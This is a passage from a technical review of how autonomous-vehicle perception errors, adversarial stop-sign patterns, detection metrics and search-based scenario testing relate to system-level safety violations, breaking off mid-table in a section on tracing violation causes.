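Extending the memory from three frames to six almost eliminates the problem if misses are independent, but only halves it if they are clustered. Forty frames would be enough in both cases, but at ten frames a second the car would keep reacting to objects for four seconds after they had gone. Uber's software in Tempe dropped an object's history whenever its class changed, so it effectively had a memory of one frame for this kind of error.

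If the recordings are continuous, testers can find clustered misses without a simulator. They can count the longest run of misses for each object within braking distance and compare it with the tracker's limit. This is one of the easiest ways to improve an offline test, and the tracker's limit is the only fact testers need about the rest of the system.

### Attacks that fool the detector but not the car

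Researchers have attacked detectors with printed patterns that make them miss a stop sign. They normally report the share of frames in which the attack works. Wang and colleagues tested whether such an attack would make a car run the sign.

Researchers filmed real signs bearing attack patterns at distances from 4 to 45 metres and measured how often detectors detected the signs, using five combinations of attack and detector. They then simulated a car with a standard tracker and Apollo's planner, and removed detections of the sign at the measured rates.

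On average, the attacks hid the sign in about 45 percent of frames. But where the car stopped properly without an attack, it did not cross the stop line in any attacked run at 25, 30 or 35 mph. In one case, the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, and the detector still found the sign in 90.4 percent of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The tracker was therefore already following the sign before the car had to brake, so whether the detector found it at 40 metres made no difference.

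Averaging over distance also made some attacks look stronger than they were. One had a success rate of 71.2 percent against YOLO v2, an older detector. But YOLO v2 never detected an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres, and an ordinary sign scored the same way would have had a success rate of 66.4 percent.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the rest of the system, including the car's braking distance. The share of runs with a violation rose by about 70 percentage points on average. For one attack on the newer YOLO v5, the share of frames in which the sign was hidden rose only from 41 to 62 percent, but violations at 35 mph rose from none to all ten runs.

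The finding that the original attacks had no effect holds only for stop signs and particular settings. When the simulated car braked more gently, at 3.4 m/s², one of the original attacks caused violations in 20 percent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 percent with Autoware's. An original attack designed to hide pedestrians led to collisions in about 47 percent of runs. Each result comes from ten runs, so finding no violations is compatible with a true violation rate as high as 26 percent.

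The simulation probably also made the car look safer than it would be in practice, because it drew each miss at random, with a probability that depended only on the distance. A pattern that makes a network miss the sign in one frame will often do so again in the next, when the view has hardly changed. Real misses are therefore likely to be clustered, and a real tracker would lose the sign more often than the simulated one did.

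Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on this question in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*. They call an attack "system-level" if it manipulates the vehicle's surroundings to make the whole vehicle break a requirement, and "model-level" if it targets a model in isolation. Their search returned 9,748 papers, and they kept 21. Thirteen of these attack perception, seven attack single networks that drive the car directly, and one attacks prediction and planning. None attacks learned localisation or control. These counts show where researchers have looked and are not evidence that the other components are robust. The attacks are split fairly evenly between systems with one type of sensor and systems that fuse several, so fusion is not a defence in itself.

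For ordinary testing, the more useful part is the distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks. An untargeted attacker causes any error and sees what the vehicle does, while a targeted attacker chooses an error for its effect on the vehicle, such as a steering angle with its sign reversed. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, targeted attacks are more effective but require deeper knowledge of the system. A tester who relies on an average test score treats all errors as untargeted. A tester who knows the system can instead work out which wrong output, at which moment, would make the car break a requirement, and measure how often the component produces that output.

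### Which detection score best predicts driving

The standard score for a detector is average precision. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Raising the confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. Within a class, every missed object counts the same, so missing a car parked far down a side street counts as much as missing one braking just ahead.

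Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring detections by their effect on a planner. They trained a neural planner on recorded traffic to output, for each quarter of a second over the next four seconds, the probability that the car will be in each cell of a grid. They run it once with the true objects, *o*\*, and once with the detector's objects, *o*. The score, which they call PKL, adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

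$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\big), \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose there are two cells, "behind the cyclist" and "alongside the cyclist", and one time step. Given the true objects, the planner assigns the cells probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the detector misses the cyclist, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9, and the score is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9, or about 1.76. If the detector instead misses a distant parked car, the probabilities might become 0.88 and 0.12, and the score about 0.002. Both errors are a single missed object, but the first scores nearly 900 times higher.

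Philion and colleagues showed people scenes in which PKL and the standard scores differed on which detections were worse. People's judgments matched PKL 79 percent of the time. This is evidence that the score matches human intuition about danger, but it doesn't show that the score predicts violations. The calculation also assumes that nobody in the scene reacts to anyone else during those four seconds. Because PKL measures any change of plan, detecting a phantom pedestrian and stopping needlessly can score as badly as missing a real one.

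Schreier and colleagues tested the general idea in closed loop. They trained eight types of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 detectors. Each drove 36 routes in CARLA with the same tracker, planner and controller. They then calculated how closely each offline score correlated with the results:

| Offline score | Correlation with overall driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
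|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The nuScenes Detection Score, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, orientation and speed, did best at predicting collisions. Both planner-based scores did worse than ordinary average precision. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, its correlation with collisions rose to 0.955. The offline scores took about four minutes to calculate, while the driving test took three days per detector.

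This does not refute Philion and colleagues, because the planner-based scores in the table are distances between paths, not PKL. A distance between two paths depends on a single planned trajectory, whereas PKL also reflects changes in the probabilities the planner assigns to the alternatives. The correlations are also imprecise because they come from only 16 detectors. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.44 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.77, and about 0.74 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.90. The half-trained detectors probably raised all the correlations, because detectors that differ a lot are easier to rank.

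The strong correlations are compatible with the poor agreement that Ul Haq and colleagues found. Schreier and colleagues averaged each detector's results over 36 routes and compared detectors with one another, whereas Ul Haq and colleagues compared the results of one network in one scenario at a time. An offline score can be useful for choosing the better of two detectors but a poor predictor of whether a car will get through a particular junction. It also doesn't show how high a score needs to be.

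Other researchers have kept the standard scores but given more weight to dangerous errors. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that the direction of an error matters. If a truck is 20 metres ahead, predicted boxes at 19 and 21 metres are equally inaccurate, but only the one at 21 metres might make the car brake too late. Their score, NDS-USC, is higher when the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object.

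In closed-loop simulations from the same team's earlier work, this score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.806 for the nuScenes Detection Score and 0.699 for average precision. Average precision did far better in the CARLA tests by Schreier and colleagues, so these correlations depend on the detectors, the planner and the scenarios. A team therefore can't assume that a correlation measured on another car will hold for its own.

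Liao and colleagues also found that the weighting can change how much extra sensor data appears to help. They compared a lidar detector that used only the vehicle's sensor with one that also used roadside sensors. For objects visible from the car, the roadside data raised average precision from 57.0 to 67.5 percent. When the score gave extra weight to the side of each object that faces the car, it rose only from 55.1 to 55.8 percent. The roadside data removed false detections, but the combined detector tended to place vehicles slightly too far away.

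They then used a similar weighting to train SparseDrive, a network that handles everything from detection to planning. The collision rate fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, although the nuScenes Detection Score also fell by about one point. A "collision" here means that the planned path crosses another road user's recorded position in the nuScenes dataset. Because the car never drove the planned path, errors could not accumulate.

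*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) weights each object by how soon the car might hit it and how badly someone would be hurt. It also combines object detection with lane detection, because a missed car in the next lane matters more if the system has misjudged where its own lane ends. In one example, the detector misses a car approaching from the left that is about to cause a collision. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 as the cars converge, while the paper's object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04.

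They tested the score on 159 accident scenarios with artificial detection errors, and without a planner or any driving. This shows that the score falls when it is supposed to, but not that a car with a higher score has fewer accidents. The evidence for the four approaches differs accordingly:

| Score | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PKL (Philion and colleagues) | Human judgments of recorded scenes | People preferred it in 79% of disagreements |
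| Change in planned path (Schreier and colleagues) | Collisions in closed-loop simulation | Weaker than average precision |
| NDS-USC (Liao and colleagues) | Collision rate in closed-loop simulation | Stronger than average precision |
| EPSM (Gamerdinger and colleagues) | Accident scenarios with artificial errors | Fell in dangerous cases, with no driving test |

On this evidence, ordinary detection scores are good enough to discard poor detectors early, and giving nearby objects more weight makes the scores better predictors of collisions. None of the scores in the table measures how long a run of misses lasts. That would be difficult to measure with the nuScenes recordings, which several of these studies use, because objects in them are labelled only twice a second. A detector could miss three lidar sweeps in a row between two labelled moments.

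### Putting the errors into a model of the whole loop

Engineers can put the full pattern of a component's errors into a model of the system instead of reducing the errors to one score. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for the self-steering aircraft discussed earlier, which uses an experimental Boeing system. The system's network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

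The method starts with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network gives each estimate for each true state. To keep the number of states small, they divided the aircraft's position into five ranges and its heading into three. The matrix for heading, from 11,108 images, looks like this:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
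| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The percentages become probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each step of the simulated flight draws an estimate using the probabilities in the row for the true state, looks up the controller's response, and moves the aircraft accordingly. A program called a model checker calculates the probability of reaching a forbidden state. This calculation does not require a model of the camera or the network's internal workings, so the size of the network makes no difference.

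In the published model, the aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. There is a 26.6 percent chance that the controller turns it right, nearly always because the network misclassifies "straight" as "left". If it does, the aircraft is then to the right of the centreline and heading right, and there is a 3.7 percent chance that the controller turns it right again, mainly because the network estimates that it is on the centreline and heading left. That second turn breaks the 35-degree limit, so the chance of a violation within two steps is about 0.266 × 0.037, or 1 percent.

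The opposite route, two left turns in a row, adds almost nothing to the early risk, because the network rarely misjudges a left heading. Nearly all of that risk lies on one side, which can't be inferred from the network's overall heading accuracy of 70 percent.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a runtime guard that rejects suspicious images and takes new ones. About 82 percent of images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76 percent. In the same two-step calculation, the chance of a violation drops from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent. A six-point gain in accuracy more than halves the risk because the guard removes many of the cases in which the network mistakes "right" for "left".

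Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that errors are independent given the true state, so that an error at one step does not make an error at the next more likely. Low sun would break this assumption. Suppose the sun is low 30.4 percent of the time, stays low for both steps, and causes every case in which the network mistakes "straight" or "right" for "left". The confusion matrix is the same, but the chance of a violation within two steps is about 3 percent instead of 1. This is the problem of clustered misses again, and a confusion matrix cannot reveal it because it does not record the order of the images.

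Păsăreanu and colleagues state two other assumptions, that errors in position and heading are independent of each other and that operating conditions match those in the test images. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) show how badly the second assumption can fail in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25 percent on a set of bright images and 53.87 percent on a set of dark ones.

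If the aircraft spends half its time in each kind of light, the average error rate is 27.4 percent, which implies a 2.1 percent chance of three errors in a row. Calculated separately for each kind of light, the chance is 0.07 percent in bright conditions and 9.8 percent in dark ones, an average of 4.9 percent. Pooling the images therefore understates the risk by more than half. Watson and colleagues build a separate matrix for each lighting condition and link the resulting models in sequence. They can also bound the risk when the order of conditions is unknown. This removes the dependence between errors that lighting causes, but an expert still has to list the relevant conditions, and errors within each one have to be independent.

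The percentages are also estimates. The network mistook "right" for "left" in 211 of 1,972 images, so the true rate probably lies between 9.3 and 12.1 percent. It never mistook "left" for "right" in 2,101 images, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14 percent, but the model sets this rate to zero. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the violation probabilities, but the computation could not get beyond four steps in two hours, whereas 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second without the intervals.

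Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, start with a model in which every transition has a range of probabilities. The model checker finds the worst case within those ranges. They then collect data where the system will operate and calculate how likely it is that the true probabilities fall inside the ranges. The result has two parts, for example a 90 percent chance that the model applies at a particular airport and, if it does, at most a 2 percent chance of a violation. Wider ranges make the model more likely to apply but weaken its guarantee. So far, they have tried the method only on two small problems, a synthetic path-following task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill.

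The worst-case analysis of the taxiing aircraft by Păsăreanu and colleagues uses no probabilities to work out what the network must never do. It allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, so it needs no assumption about independence. However, Watson and colleagues point out that methods of this type don't measure the risk if the network breaks the resulting requirement. A network that is wrong about the heading 30 percent of the time may well break it.

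The choice of requirement can matter as much as the method. On the images in the 2023 analysis, TaxiNet's position estimates were off by 1.185 metres on average, which seems tolerable if the aircraft may stray 8 metres. But in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and an average error of that size is most of that limit. That study ran TaxiNet in a flight simulator for 30 seconds at a time from different starting positions. Such a test needs no independence assumption, because each image follows from the one before, with the sun in the same position. But it covers only the starting positions and conditions that a person or search program selects.

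## Searching for violations that arise between components

Testers can't simulate every situation a car might encounter. Ten settings with ten values each give ten billion scenarios, which would take one computer about 95,000 years at five minutes per run. Testers therefore use search programs like the one that found Openpilot's fusion errors. These programs choose new scenarios based on how close earlier runs came to a safety violation. To find violations that arise between components, the program must search for a situation and a pattern of component outputs that are dangerous in combination.

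### Setting up a test campaign

Testers first choose the scenario space, meaning which settings can vary and the range of each. Some base it on accident data. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, used language models to turn US crash records into simulated scenarios, and found failures when limited to 20 scenarios. Others base it on the software. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, went through the planner code of Baidu's Apollo and listed 80 possible transitions between driving situations, such as from following a lane to waiting at a stop sign. They combined the transitions they could simulate with 32 possible behaviors of a nearby vehicle.

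Scenarios based on crash records are realistic but cover only what has already gone wrong, whereas a list taken from the code can include situations that no recorded crash involved. If the search space is too narrow, the violations are all similar, but if it is too wide, many runs start from contradictory conditions, such as a "leading" car that is behind, or end in crashes that no driver could have avoided.

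The next choice is what to vary:

| What varies | Advantage | Sign of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings only | The real components produced every violation | The violations nearly all come from the weakest component |
| Component outputs only | Testers can start before the component exists | The violations need outputs that no real component gives |
| Both | The search can find dangerous combinations | There are so many settings that the search does no better than chance |

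Adding random errors to components' outputs is a poor way to find violations. Wang and colleagues, who built the testing tool MoDitector, took 100 scenarios that the open-source driving system Pylot had completed safely and disturbed one component's output at a time. Shifting the points of forecast paths by up to 10 centimetres caused failures in about 1 percent of runs, and even shifts of up to a metre caused failures in only 45 percent.

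The search therefore needs a score that guides it towards the harmful errors. The usual score is the smallest distance between the car and anything else during the run. This is easy to calculate, but it steers the search towards whichever component fails most easily. When Wang and colleagues ran BehAVExplor, a general search tool, 75 of the collisions it found involved errors in only one component, and in 57 of these that component was the motion predictor.

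Searching with a score based on one requirement also wastes time if the system never breaks that requirement. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) searches for violations of many requirements at once. Its method changes the surroundings during the run, for example by altering the weather or another car's speed, and favours changes that bring the system closer to breaking any requirement it has not yet broken. The simplest check on a score is to run random scenarios with the same budget, because the score isn't helping if they reveal as many violations.

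Testers should then rerun each failure with the same settings. If it doesn't recur, either the simulator is adding randomness or the failure depends on timing that the settings don't control. A violation that occurs in one run out of five may still be real, but testers should report how often it occurs.

Finally, testers need to remove duplicates, since a search that finds one violation will usually find many slight variations of it. Kim and colleagues ran 20,635 tests and recorded 520 hazardous behaviours, which they grouped into 156 cases and traced by hand to 15 causes.

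### A hazard boundary in numbers

The hazard boundary of a component separates the combinations of scenario and component behaviour that lead to a violation from those that don't. Suppose a parked van comes into view *g* metres ahead of a car travelling at speed *v*. The car starts braking at 6 m/s² after a detection delay *τ*, and must stop at least 1.5 metres short of the van. The longest safe delay is

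$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{g - 1.5 - v^2/12}{v}$$

For three speeds and three gaps, this gives:

| Speed | Van 20 m ahead | Van 30 m ahead | Van 40 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 15 m/s | No safe delay | 0.65 s | 1.3 s |
| 20 m/s | No safe delay | No safe delay | 0.26 s |

With a delay of 0.8 seconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s stops 3.7 metres short of a van that was 20 metres away. With the same delay at 15 m/s and the van 30 metres away, the car hits the van at 3 m/s.

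In the three cells with no safe delay, the car is already going too fast for the gap, so even a perfect detector wouldn't help. A search that varies the detector's delay in those scenarios wastes computation.

### Searching the loop and the classifier separately

In this example, a formula gives the boundary. A network that processes camera images has no such formula, and a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256<sup>1,800,000</sup> different values. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) split the search to deal with this in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*. Falsification means searching for a run that breaks a formal requirement, which in this paper is written in signal temporal logic.

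They first replace the network with an imaginary one that is always right, and find the set of scenarios *U*<sup>+</sup> in which the car meets the requirement. They repeat this with a network that is always wrong, which gives a second set, *U*<sup>−</sup>. The scenarios in which the network's answer matters are the "region of uncertainty":

$$U_{\mathrm{rou}} = U^{+} \setminus U^{-}$$

The search targets scenarios that are safe with a perfect network but not with a useless one. The calculations for the perfect and useless networks don't need any pictures. A separate program then tests the real network on pictures that correspond to these scenarios and looks for mistakes. Finally, simulating the whole system with those mistakes shows which ones cause a violation.

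Their main test system was a simulated emergency braking system in a car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph, from up to 60 metres away. Radars measured distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that a neural network used camera images to warn the controller of obstacles. To test networks for this task, they generated 1,000 pictures of a car on a desert road, varying only its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. One of the networks, AlexNet, tended to miss cars in the middle of the road.

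Only some of AlexNet's mistakes led to crashes. Missing a car 40 metres away at 25 mph caused a crash, but missing one 50 metres away at 28 mph did not. When Dreossi and colleagues moved the pictured car sideways so that the network recognised it, crashes from 45 metres at 27 mph and from 56 metres at 31 mph no longer happened. This counterfactual test ties those crashes to the network's mistakes. The controller probably contributed too, because a car braking at 4 m/s² from 25 mph needs only about 16 metres to stop, well within the radars' range.

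In a second simulator, they tested a network that detected cows on the road and was 95 percent accurate on its validation images. They skipped the perfect and always-wrong versions of the network and went directly to pictures that it misclassified. They report that most of these pictures made the car hit the cow, but give no count.

The study doesn't compare this method with a search of the whole system at once, so it shows that the method can find violations but not how much time it saves. The region of uncertainty can also be too small, because a component that is sometimes wrong can be more dangerous than one that is always wrong. A detector that places a vehicle a metre too far away in every sweep doesn't affect the tracker's speed estimate, but one that does so in every other sweep can distort it. The method would exclude a scenario that is safe with the constant error, even if it is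 unsafe with the intermittent one.

### Driving features that work alone

In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) looked for violations that arise between components running in parallel. They tested SafeDrive, a system from the Luxembourg company IEE with four features: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking for other obstacles. All four can command the brakes and the throttle, so an integration component chooses among their commands. If cruise control commands acceleration to follow the car in front while a pedestrian steps out, the integration component has to give priority to pedestrian protection's command.

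They call a violation a feature interaction failure if the car breaks a requirement when all the features are running but meets it in the same scenario when only the responsible feature is running.

The search tries to break every requirement in every branch of the integration component's code. For each branch-requirement pair, a scenario gets a score from 3 down to 0. The score stays above 2 until the run reaches the branch. It then stays between 1 and 2 until the integration component replaces the responsible feature's command with a less safe one. After that, the score depends on how close the car comes to breaking the requirement.

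Suppose pedestrian protection commands 80 percent braking and the integration component outputs 40 percent. The program converts a distance of *d* metres to the pedestrian into a score of *d*/(*d* + 1). Passing 3 metres away scores 0.75, passing 1 metre away scores 0.5, and hitting the pedestrian scores 0. For each target not yet reached, the program keeps the scenario with the lowest score and alters it to make new ones.

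Each scenario set the starting positions and speeds of the car, a car ahead and a pedestrian, as well as the position of a traffic sign and the thickness of the fog. The searches ran for 12 hours each in the simulator PreScan, on two versions of SafeDrive with different priority rules. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared the full score with two simpler ones, repeating each search 20 times:

| Score rewards | Failures found, version 1 | Failures found, version 2 |
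|---|---|---|
| Reaching branches | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Reaching branches and breaking requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Both of these, and unsafe overriding | 5.9 | 7.2 |

All three scores led to tests that reached every branch of the integration component, so tests can cover all of that component's code and still miss almost all the known interaction failures. The full score outperformed the other two only after about three hours, so a short trial would have shown no benefit from using it.

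IEE's engineers reviewed four randomly chosen failures. They agreed that interactions had caused all four, had not known about any of them, and saw ways to prevent them by changing the integration component. This is unusually good evidence for a testing study, although the sample is small and nothing indicates that the features were learned. Testing one feature alone can also mislead. For example, switching off cruise control may change the car's speed, so the car reaches the crossing before or after the pedestrian and the violation disappears for an unrelated reason.

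### Evolving scenarios and detector outputs together

*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) searches for the hazard boundary of the object detector in Pylot. The search program generates the detector's outputs itself instead of running a particular detector, and feeds them to the rest of the system, so the result still applies to a retrained detector.

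The program keeps a population of scenarios and a population of detector output sequences. A scenario has seven settings, such as the weather and the shape of the road. An output sequence contains up to two objects, each with a label, a start and end time, and a start and end box. The program moves each object's box smoothly from start to end.

In each round, the program pairs members of the two populations and simulates each new pair in CARLA. It marks a pair unsafe if the car comes within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front. It then scores each pair for closeness to the boundary, and each scenario or output sequence gets the best score among its pairs. For the next round, the program keeps the best member and a few different ones from each population, and creates new members by combining and altering existing ones.

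The score treats safety as a probability because similar runs can end differently. Sharifi and colleagues placed the boundary where 10 percent of similar runs are unsafe. For each pair, the program estimates the unsafe share among similar pairs it has already run, with a 95 percent confidence interval from *L* to *U*. The score, where lower is better, is

$$\frac{\max\left(|U - 0.1|,\ |L - 0.1|\right)}{0.9}$$

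If 2 of 20 similar runs were unsafe, the estimate is exactly 10 percent, but the interval runs from 2.8 to 30.1 percent and the score is 0.22. With 20 unsafe runs out of 200, the estimate is the same but the score falls to 0.05. The program therefore scores better when it explores an area thoroughly before treating it as part of the boundary.

Each search had a budget of 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each. Sharifi and colleagues ran it ten times and compared it with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves scenarios and outputs as a single population. The table shows the average number of clearly different points each method found near the boundary:

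| Score required | Random search | Genetic algorithm | Two populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Below 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| Below 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| Below 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

The genetic algorithm did better at the strictest of these thresholds because it concentrates its runs, and under the formula a score below 0.03 takes more than 400 runs in one small area. The two populations spread their runs out, which is more useful for mapping the boundary. None of the three methods found any points below 0.01, which is unsurprising, since a score that low would take over 4,000 similar runs.

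Many of the invented outputs may be ones that no real detector would produce, such as a pedestrian moving steadily across an empty sky. Sharifi and colleagues reply that this does no harm, because a real system will never reach that part of the map. That answer is good enough for building a runtime guard, which only has to recognise dangerous combinations when they occur. But a team that wants to know how unsafe its present car is would first have to check which of the dangerous outputs its own detector produces, and how often.

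The smooth boxes also leave out errors that real detectors make. The program allows at most two objects, each with one fixed label, so it can't represent a label that keeps switching, like the one in the Uber crash.

### Aiming the search at one component

MoDitector varies the vehicle's surroundings and leaves the real components in place. The tester chooses one component of Pylot, and MoDitector searches for collisions in which only that component made an error during the last half second.

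To decide this automatically, the program evaluates each component on the inputs it received. It compares the detector's boxes with the true ones, giving nearby objects more weight. It compares a forecast with the other vehicle's actual path, after shifting that path by the detector's position error so that a misplaced box doesn't count as a prediction error. A plan counts as wrong if it crosses a forecast position, even if the forecast was wrong. For the controller, the program measures how far the car's movement differs from the plan.

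A scenario scores well if the chosen component's error is large, the average error of the others is small, and the car comes close to a collision. The program makes small changes to high-scoring scenarios and large changes to the rest. The score adds quantities in different units, such as metres and counts of crossed positions, so the component whose errors have the largest numerical values can dominate it.

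Wang and colleagues used four starting situations, two on a highway and two at junctions. Each search lasted three hours, and they repeated it three times. These are the average numbers of qualifying collisions, added up over the four situations:

| Component at fault | Random search | Better of two general tools | MoDitector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 7.7 | 18.3 | 55.3 |
| Motion predictor | 23.3 | 25.3 | 75.3 |
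| Planner | 34.0 | 34.3 | 71.7 |
| Controller | 4.6 | 7.0 | 14.3 |

MoDitector found at least twice as many qualifying collisions as the general tools did for every component. For the planner, the general tools did no better than chance. The counts include every qualifying collision, and the published procedure has no step for removing duplicates, so the counts may represent far fewer distinct problems.

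Wang and colleagues reran the collisions with the chosen component's outputs corrected. About 89 percent of the collisions disappeared when that component was the detector or the predictor, and all of them disappeared when it was the planner or the controller. The planner and controller results are weak evidence of what caused the collisions, because the "correct" plan or command was to brake immediately, which prevents most collisions whatever their cause.

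For interaction failures, the main drawback is the rule that only one component may err. When Wang and colleagues ran the two general tools on Pylot, this rule excluded 47 of the 98 collisions found by one tool and 190 of the 265 found by the other, mostly because several components had made errors. Some of the excluded collisions are probably interaction failures in the loose sense. They plan to extend the tool to several components at once.

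### Planner testing in 2026

Much of the newest work tests planners. *PlannerForge* (2026) describes language-model agents that write, select and modify scenarios for motion planners. Its scenarios led to collisions in 20.0 percent of runs, compared with 6.1 percent for an earlier generator, Scenario Factory 2.0. A higher collision rate means a better test only if a good driver could have avoided the collisions.

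*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) addresses this by checking whether a reference braking response avoids the crash. It tested two learned planners, running each one four times on every scenario. In avoidable scenarios where another vehicle braked in front of the car, Flow Planner failed in 58 percent and Diffusion Planner in 15 percent, always by causing a collision.

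Kim and colleagues ran Apollo's planner with the rest of the system, and some of the failures they found involve more than one component. In one, the detector did not reliably report a stopped vehicle until it was about 20 metres away. The car could still have stopped in about 6.5 metres, but a step that smooths the planned path for comfort prevented full braking, and the car crashed. In another, the planner allowed a lane change only if the centres of the two lanes were at most 3.8 metres apart. The planner measured 3.88 metres on the map, so it silently abandoned the lane change, and the car got stuck.

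Many of the 520 hazardous behaviours were of this second kind, in which the car stood still or failed to complete its task. At most 113 belong to categories that include collisions, so the total is not a count of dangerous crashes.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to groups of automated cars. It presents a program that searches for simple scenarios in which several such cars affect one another. Tests that use scripted traffic overlook these scenarios. The interactions are between vehicles rather than components, but the same reasoning applies because each car may behave acceptably until it meets another.

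### Limits of searching in simulation

A search can only find violations that the simulator can produce. Kim and colleagues could test only 30 of Apollo's 80 transitions, partly because their simulator's maps lacked markings for features such as yield signs and parking spaces. Wang and colleagues suggest that MoDitector found few controller failures partly because driving scenarios don't include sudden changes in the car's load. Neither gap is evidence that those parts of the system are safe. A simulated violation can also come from a flaw in the simulator, so teams should recreate a sample of their failures on a test track if they can do so safely.

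CARLA moves pedestrians at random, so two runs with the same settings can end differently, which makes the results harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by making the simulator and the driving software advance in step, as Zhong and colleagues did for Openpilot. This makes failures easier to reproduce but removes the irregular timing that causes some interaction failures in real cars. A team therefore also needs some runs with realistic delays, and should measure how often failures occur across those runs.

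Dreossi and colleagues state that such a search can't be expected to prove a system correct. Suppose a team runs 1,300 randomly chosen scenarios, the same number as in one of the searches by Sharifi and colleagues, and sees no violation. With 95 percent confidence, the true rate is below about 0.23 percent, or one violation in every 430 scenarios. That rate would be far too high for a car that meets hundreds of such situations a day. Even this weak guarantee holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of the driving the car will do, and a search program doesn't choose its scenarios that way.

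## Tracing a violation to its cause

A search program can leave a team with hundreds of recorded violations, and each recording is hard to read. Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* that a driving system can generate more than 100 messages a second, and that one planning message can contain over a thousand numbers. Experienced researchers on their team commonly needed half a day or more to understand one recording. Several groups have therefore built tools that look for the cause automatically.

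### From a recording to a tested hypothesis

Components publish at different rates, so the analyst first aligns their messages in time. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) divides each recording into frames of 0.08 seconds, the interval at which the fastest component publishes. If a component sent nothing during a frame, *ACAV* copies its last message forward. This makes the outputs easy to compare but can hide timing faults, because an old message then looks current. An analyst who suspects a timing fault needs the original timestamps.

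The analyst then marks the moment of the violation and works backwards, comparing each component's output with the ground truth. The earliest clear difference is a starting point for hypotheses. A useful hypothesis specifies a component, its error and how the error led to the violation, such as "The predictor forecast that the cyclist would stay by the kerb, so the planner didn't slow down."

The last step is a counterfactual test of the hypothesis. Before correcting anything, the analyst should rerun the scenario unchanged several times. If the violation occurs in only three of five unchanged runs, a single clean run after the correction is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since it had a 40 percent chance of happening without the correction. Five clean runs in a row would have only about a 1 percent chance.

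### Why the first abnormal output need not be the cause

Suppose a car passes a cyclist with 0.4 metres to spare, and the recording contains four abnormal outputs:

| Seconds before the pass | Abnormal output | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | The localisation estimate jumps 30 cm sideways, then recovers | Incidental anomaly |
| 2.5 | The predictor forecasts that the cyclist will stay by the kerb, though she is drifting left | Source fault |
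| 2.4 | The planner keeps its speed and plans a path close to her | Propagated effect |
| 0.6 | The planner suddenly orders hard braking | Compensating response |

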